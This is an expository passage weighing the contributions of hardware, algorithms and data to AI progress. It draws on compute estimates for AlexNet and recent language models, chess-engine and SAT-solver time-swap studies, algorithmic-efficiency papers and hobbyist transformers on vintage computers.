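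In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton, at the University of Toronto, entered a network with 60 million weights in a contest to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. The right label was missing from its five best guesses for 15.3% of the photographs, against 26.2% for the runner-up. They had trained it for five or six days on two graphics processors, video-game chips that do many calculations at once. The 1.2 million training photographs came from ImageNet, a collection that Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues had gathered from the web and paid online workers to label. The Toronto team also improved the program. One change, a simpler kind of unit, let a small test network learn about six times as fast.

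The compute is easy to estimate. The network needs about 1.4 billion operations to label a photograph and roughly three times as many to learn from one:

- 1.4 billion × 3 = 4.2 billion operations for each training photograph.
- 4.2 billion × 1.2 million photographs × about 90 passes through the collection = roughly 4.5 × 10^17 operations.

At the 704's 12,000 additions a second, that training would take 1.2 million years. Running the finished network would take about 32 hours for each photograph, plus several hours to read the weights from nearly seventy tapes. So someone with a 704 could have used this program but could not have trained it, or written it by hand, because nobody knows the right values for its 60 million weights until a computer finds them.

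Training needs data as well as a method and a machine, and the 1955 claim leaves data out. One colour photograph at the size the Toronto team used takes up about 1.6 million bits, more than the 704's largest fast memory could hold, and the training collection would have filled some 58,000 of its tapes. The photographs existed because millions of people had bought digital cameras and put their pictures on the web. The supply of data grew partly because computers had become cheap and common, although somebody still had to decide to collect it.

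Compute can sometimes replace data. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess and Go entirely by playing against itself. This works when a program can generate its own experience and check the outcome. Self-play would not teach a program what a street looks like or how people use words.

### Language models and the largest training runs

Large language models are neural networks that learn from an enormous amount of human writing to predict the next piece of text. In September 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, asked Sutton whether they were an example of his lesson. Sutton said they clearly use massive computation, up to the limits of the internet, but are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would be another instance of the lesson. Later in the conversation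 he called the lesson an "empirical observation about a particular period in history" that need not hold for the next seventy years.

A recent comparison of OpenAI's models gives some evidence on the value of trial and error. It comes from Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and appears in a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) distinguishes pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, from the reinforcement learning that follows. GPT-4o and o1 predicted text almost equally well after pretraining, but GPT-4o scored 127 on Anthropic's combined index of capability tests and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than the later model o3, but scored 137 to o3's 149. Kaplan attributed such gains to large-scale reinforcement learning.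 These gains support Sutton's confidence in learning from experience, but OpenAI got them from models that had first learned from human writing, which Sutton considers the wrong place to start.

The compute used to train frontier language models has risen fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in all, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated November 2026). Epoch AI has also listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, but a newer estimate is higher. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, quotes estimates from The New York Times' *What are data centers doing?* (2026) that OpenAI used 1.8 × 10^19 calculations to train GPT-1 in 2018 and nearly 10^27 to train GPT-6 Astra in 2026. That is about a fifty-million-fold increase in eight years, and the GPT-6 Astra run took some two billion times as much calculation as the Toronto network.

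A brain does about 10^24 operations in thirty years, by Carlsmith's middle figure of 10^15 FLOP a second. That is a thousandth of the number used to train GPT-6 Astra. The model covers far more subjects than any person does, but McCarthy would probably still have taken the difference in computation as a sign that better learning methods remain to be found.

Some frontier models need much less compute. As 机器之心 reported, Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that it had trained most of that year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with under 10^26 FLOP. In a reply to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, Vladimir Nesov noted that the company's largest models could have used more, since the disclosure covered only "most" models. Kaplan attributed the lower compute use to better algorithms, which he said had produced most of the recent growth in capability. He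 added that compute was still perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, reinforcement learning and generating training data. In 1976, Moravec had similarly defended raw computing power as a means of finding better programs.

### Machines, methods, data and money

The fivefold yearly growth in training compute comes mostly from higher spending. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training rises 3.5-fold a year, and that each year since 2023 a dollar has bought about 1.49 times as much chip performance as the year before. The product is 5.2, close to the growth in compute. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for about three quarters of the increase, and the falling cost of computation, which Sutton gave as the ultimate reason for his lesson, accounts for about a quarter.

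Better programs also persuaded investors to pay for more machines. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, after OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. A chart on which compute and capability rise together therefore cannot show which caused the other.

Moravec's standstill is the closest this history comes to an experiment, because for thirty years the machines changed little while researchers were free to improve the programs. He took the slow progress as proof that machines were the limit. But the same researchers developed backpropagation and statistical speech recognition in those years, and Moravec himself wrote that after 1990 "seeds long ago alleged barren are suddenly sprouting." The value of these methods became clear only on faster machines, which would have been much less useful without them. Dividing the credit would require the kind of rule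 Hanson asked for, which this history does not supply because everything grew together.

Nearly all of this evidence concerns the decades after the Dartmouth proposal. Moravec does mention two programs that IBM had running by 1958 on a computer of the proposal's own period, the 704. Alex Bernstein's chess program "played atrociously". Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which learned for itself how to score positions, went on to beat a strong human player, Robert Nealey. The two programs are hard to compare directly because checkers is simpler than chess, but Samuel got far more out of a computer of that period than most of his contemporaries had.

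## Studies that separate the machine's share from the program's

The longest record that researchers have used to separate the effect of faster machines from that of better programs starts with Alex Bernstein's chess program for the IBM 704. In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) followed computer chess from that program, which they date to 1957, to a 2019 world championship entrant. They measured strength in Elo, a rating computed from results between players, and compute as the number of positions a program examined each second. Compute grew by a factor of about 100 million over that period.

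On average, programs with ten times the compute were rated 242 Elo points higher, a gap at which the stronger player can expect to score about 80%. Across the 31 programs in the calculation, differences in compute accounted for 88% of the variation in rating. The remaining 12% reflected everything else, including program improvements that did not depend on compute.

The 88% figure appears to count against the 1955 claim, but it does not show that faster machines alone produced that much of the progress. In their conclusion, Thompson and colleagues wrote that the share of computing power implicitly includes "the algorithm changes needed to harness it". Programs improved during the same years as machines, and a calculation based only on speed and rating attributes the gains they made together to speed. If each tenfold gain in speed had come with program improvements worth 100 points, the 242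 points would include those 100. Positions per second also depends partly on the program, since a programmer can raise it by writing more efficient code.

In Go, a tenfold increase in compute was associated with almost the same gain, 246 points, but compute accounted for only 49% of the variation. One reason may be that Go programs improved sharply after researchers introduced a new search method in 2006.

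### New chess programs on old machines

A more direct test is to change the program but keep the machine the same. In 2020 a LessWrong contributor who posts as hippke did this with Stockfish 8, a chess program released in 2016. To imitate slower computers, hippke limited how many positions the program could examine. At a simulated speed of 68 million instructions per second (MIPS), it played at about Kasparov's level. A 486 desktop from 1994 ran at about 70 MIPS, so with this program it could have matched Kasparov three years before Deep Blue did.

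hippke estimated that Stockfish needed 100 to 1,000 times less compute than the PC programs of earlier years. Moravec rated Deep Blue at roughly 3 million MIPS, about 44,000 times what Stockfish needed. McCarthy had taken Deep Blue's heavy computation as a sign of missing understanding, and he was right that a chess program could need far less. Someone in 1994 could have run the finished Stockfish program but would have had a much harder time developing it, because its developers use modern computers to test new versions in games against old ones.

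The program also lost strength quickly on the slowest machines. Halving the simulated speed from about 140,000 MIPS lowered its rating by 32 Elo points, while halving it from 8.5 MIPS lowered it by 309 points to 1,910, the level of a good club player. Even at that speed, the simulated machine was about a hundred times as fast as a 704. The experiment therefore gives little reason to expect good chess from Stockfish on a computer of the 1950s, though a program designed for such a machine might do better.

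In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), hippke tried the reverse test at the request of the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Rebel 6, an old program from a series that had won the world computer championship in 1992, played 1,000 games on a modern computer against a recent version of Stockfish and lost them all. Modern speed clearly did not make up for the old program's weaknesses, but the size of the gap can't be calculated from ratings without at least a few draws or wins.

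hippke got usable numbers from a shorter period by comparing 2013 and 2021 versions of the chess program Stockfish, along with a good desktop processor from each year. The newer processor ran the program eight times as fast, and the older version needed 32 times the compute to play as well as the newer one. That is three doublings from the machine and five from the program, which puts the program's share of the improvement at five eighths. hippke estimated it at 50 to 70%. That may be too low, because hippke calculated the machine's share by dividing the Elo gained from the faster processor by the Elo gap between the two versions on equal hardware, rather than by the sum of the two. Dividing by the sum puts the program's share at 67 to 77%. All of the games lasted 30 seconds or less.

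The two designs give different shares mainly because they differ in how they treat gains made while programs and machines were both improving. Thompson and colleagues found that ten times the compute went with an average gain of 242 points. By hippke's figures, an unchanged Stockfish gained only about 100 points from the same increase at recent speeds. Better programs probably supplied much of the difference. The choice of dates also affects the shares, because an unchanged program gained several times as much from extra compute on the slowest machines as on the fastest.

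Neither design fully shows how much chess engines improved because programmers adapted them to faster computers. If programmers mostly found ways to use new speed, their improvements would have helped little on the old machines. *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* requested experiments on this question and offered a prize of $1,000 to $10,000 for convincing ones.

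### Both swaps on real machines

In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) ran older SAT solvers on a computer from 2019 and newer ones on a computer from 1999. A SAT solver looks for a set of yes-or-no choices that makes a logical formula true. The Dartmouth proposal had dismissed trying every possible answer in turn for this kind of problem.

They gave three older and three newer solvers the same 200 problems, with a limit of 15 minutes per problem. The table shows the average number of problems solved.

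| | Computer from 1999 | Computer from 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Solvers from 1996 to 2003 | 53 | 80 |
| Solvers from 2016 to 2019 | 94 | 191 |

New solvers on the old computer did slightly better than old solvers on the new one, and Fichte and colleagues concluded that programs had contributed at least as much as hardware. But a single percentage for either contribution can mislead. On average, the new computer alone added 27 solved problems and the new solvers alone added 41, a total of 68, while the two together added 138. About half of the improvement therefore required both, and any rule for dividing that half between them would be arbitrary.

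Fichte and colleagues left out some modern problems because the 1999 machine could not have handled them, so their results are weaker evidence about the largest tasks. They also used only solvers that perform one sequence of steps at a time, so the new computer could not benefit from splitting a problem among its processors.

### How far language-model programs have improved

For neural networks, researchers usually estimate an algorithmic efficiency gain, the factor by which a newer method reduces the compute needed to match an older one's result. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier study of image recognition, which found that by 2019 newer networks could match the Toronto network of 2012 with 1/44 of the training compute. On a 704, that would cut the training time from 1.2 million years to about 27,000 years.

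For language models, Ho and colleagues collected results from 231 models published between 2012 and 2023. They measured each model's loss, which is lower when the model predicts the next piece of text better, and fitted a formula that can be written as:

loss = A / (N × n^t)^α + B / (D × d^t)^β

N is the number of weights in the model, D is the amount of training text and t is the number of years since a starting date. A, B, α and β are constants estimated from the results. Each year, better methods make a model perform as if it had n times as many weights and d times as much text. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the yearly efficiency gain is n × d.

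Ho and colleagues estimated by this method that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months. They extended the trend over the nine years from 2014 to 2023 and got a gain of about 22,000-fold. They called this a naive extrapolation, and they had not observed a gain that large in their data. Their uncertainty range for the halving time, about 5 to 14 months, implies a nine-year gain of between 200-fold and three-million-fold.

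Compute grew even faster, by about a millionfold over the same nine years. Ho and colleagues credited 60 to 95% of the improvement in prediction to larger models and more training text, and 5 to 40% to better methods. They also warned that their results gave no compelling evidence that very small models could match much larger ones. Some methods may help only at large scale, and their formula does not allow for this because it uses the same n and d for models of every size.

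### Improvements that need large machines

For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained small language models, removed recent improvements one at a time, and measured how much extra compute each model needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than half. Together they reduced it less than tenfold, partly because their effects overlapped. In one comparison, multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold reduction, but the measured reduction was 7.9-fold.

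The exception was the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models since 2017. Its main predecessor, the LSTM, processes text one piece at a time and carries a summary forward, while a transformer can compare many pieces directly. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

The transformer's advantage grows with compute because its loss falls faster than an LSTM's. If an LSTM's loss is proportional to C^−a, where C is compute, and a transformer's is proportional to C^−b, with b larger than a, then switching reduces the compute needed to reach the same loss by a factor proportional to C^(1−a/b). Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated from their measurements and estimated an advantage of about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels. For 2023, they estimated a 352-fold gain from switching to an early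 form of transformer, a further 3.7-fold gain from a better rule for balancing model size against training text, and a total gain of about 3,360-fold from all the improvements they counted.

The transformer complicates any simple ranking of programs above machines. It was a better program, which fits the 1955 claim, but much of its value depended on large machines. A researcher with a small computer could easily have dismissed it as a modest improvement. Gundlach and colleagues point out that limits on compute can therefore slow the discovery of good methods as well as their use, much as Moravec had argued in 1976.

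Programs improved far less on small machines. With 10^16 FLOP of training compute, the gain over the decade may have been only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold that Gundlach and colleagues take as typical hardware progress over ten years. 10^16 FLOP is small only by recent standards, since a 704 would have needed about 26,000 years to do it.

The large figures are extrapolations, however. The biggest transformer in these experiments had 29 million weights, whereas GPT-3, a 2020 language model, had 175 billion. Extrapolating that far turns a small error in the measured rates into a large one. Researchers have also put much more effort into finding good settings for large transformers than for large LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. The experiments also did not test improvements in training data.

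### The best models and the cheapest adequate ones

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, to separate the effects of training compute, release date and developer, and attributed the remaining variation to the individual model. Ten times the training compute roughly doubled the odds of a right answer.

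Across all 809 models, compute explained about a third of the variation in scores. Differences between individual models explained nearly half, and some companies got much more from their compute than others. At the frontier, compute explained 80 to 90% of performance. Training compute grew about 5,000-fold from Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model of the first year, to OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best of the last months. That growth was enough to account for the whole rise in score.

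The frontier result counts against the 1955 claim as a description of recent AI, because developers reached new levels of performance mainly by using more machine capacity. But it relies on an outside estimate of 4 × 10^27 FLOP for GPT-4.5, four times what The New York Times estimated for the much later GPT-6 Astra. The estimate is probably too high, which would help explain why GPT-4.5 appears to make unusually poor use of its compute. Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the models whose compute figures depended on such estimates, and compute remained the main cause of progress at the frontier. They also left out reasoning models such as o1, whose gains Kaplan attributed to large-scale reinforcement learning.

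The trend for a fixed score favours the 1955 claim. The training compute that major developers needed to reach 15% on the exam, after correcting for guessing, fell 50-fold in about two years. They had learned to get the same performance from much less capacity, which is close to what the Dartmouth proposal meant by "taking full advantage of what we have".

Part of this saving came from earlier computation, though. The efficient model at the end of the comparison was Minitron 4B, which Nvidia made by cutting down a trained model of 15 billion weights and retraining what remained on 94 billion pieces of text. Training takes about six operations per weight for each piece of text, so retraining 4 billion weights took about 2.3 × 10^21 operations, almost exactly the compute that Mertens and colleagues list for Minitron. Their figure therefore seems to leave out the compute used to train the larger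 model.

The frontier and fixed-score results are compatible. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) showed mathematically that if a score has a maximum, developers with a fixed budget eventually catch up as chips and methods improve, because the leaders' scores can't rise past the maximum. On many measures without a maximum, such as the length of task a model can complete, the leaders stay ahead. The same two models can therefore look close on one measure and far apart on another. A model that is right 99.9% of the time scores less than one point higher than one that is right 99% of the time, but it makes a tenth as many mistakes. By the estimate they give, halving the errors takes about 90 times the training compute. Better programs may thus be enough to meet a fixed standard, but building the best model still depends on machines.

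### Modern programs on computers built before 1980

A few hobbyists have tried running neural networks on very old machines. *ATTN/11*, by dbrll, describes training a transformer with 1,216 weights on a 1970s minicomputer, a PDP-11/34A with 32 kilobytes of memory. The network learned to reverse a sequence of eight digits, and got every test sequence right after five and a half minutes of training. According to daily.dev's *Training a neural network on a vintage PDP-11 from 1979*, the same program took about three and a half minutes on a later model, the PDP-11/44.

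Most of the speed came from careful programming. dbrll estimated that the first version, written in Fortran, would have needed about six and a half hours on the real machine. Giving each part of the network its own learning rate cut this to two and a half hours. The final version was written in assembly language, which controls the processor directly. It used simpler arithmetic and looked up difficult functions in tables instead of calculating them. In all, training became about 70 times as fast on the same computer.

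The program used 19.2 kilobytes, about an eighth of the largest fast memory available for a 704. A 704 with that memory could therefore have held a transformer this small, and in the 1950s the missing part was knowing how to design and train one. dbrll had that knowledge, as well as a modern computer to check the design and AI tools to help with the programming. But the result is very limited, and it does not suggest that a PDP-11 could learn to hold a conversation. An ordinary program can reverse eight digits in a few lines, and the Toronto network had about 49,000 times as many weights.

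In 2022, Andrej Karpathy rebuilt a 1989 network that read handwritten digits and trained it with modern methods on a laptop. Ho and colleagues note that he cut its error rate by 60% without making the network larger. The new training would have taken almost twelve days on the original workstation, compared with three for the original training. After that he ran out of easy improvements and thought that further large gains would need a bigger network and a more powerful computer.

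### Programs that nobody has written

All of these studies compare existing programs, so they can show that an old machine could have done more than it did, but not the most it could have done. For example, measuring the chess programs of 1994 could not have shown that a desktop computer of that year was fast enough to match Kasparov. Showing that required a better program, such as Stockfish. The existing programs are also a biased sample, because researchers with large machines have little reason to look for methods that work best on small ones. The gains that Gundlach and colleagues found at low compute may be small because little improvement was possible there, or because few people were looking for it.

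McCarthy's belief that a much more efficient program for intelligence exists remains untested. Even if researchers searched for one under a strict limit on speed and memory and failed, they would not have disproved his belief, because the right program might be one that nobody had tried.
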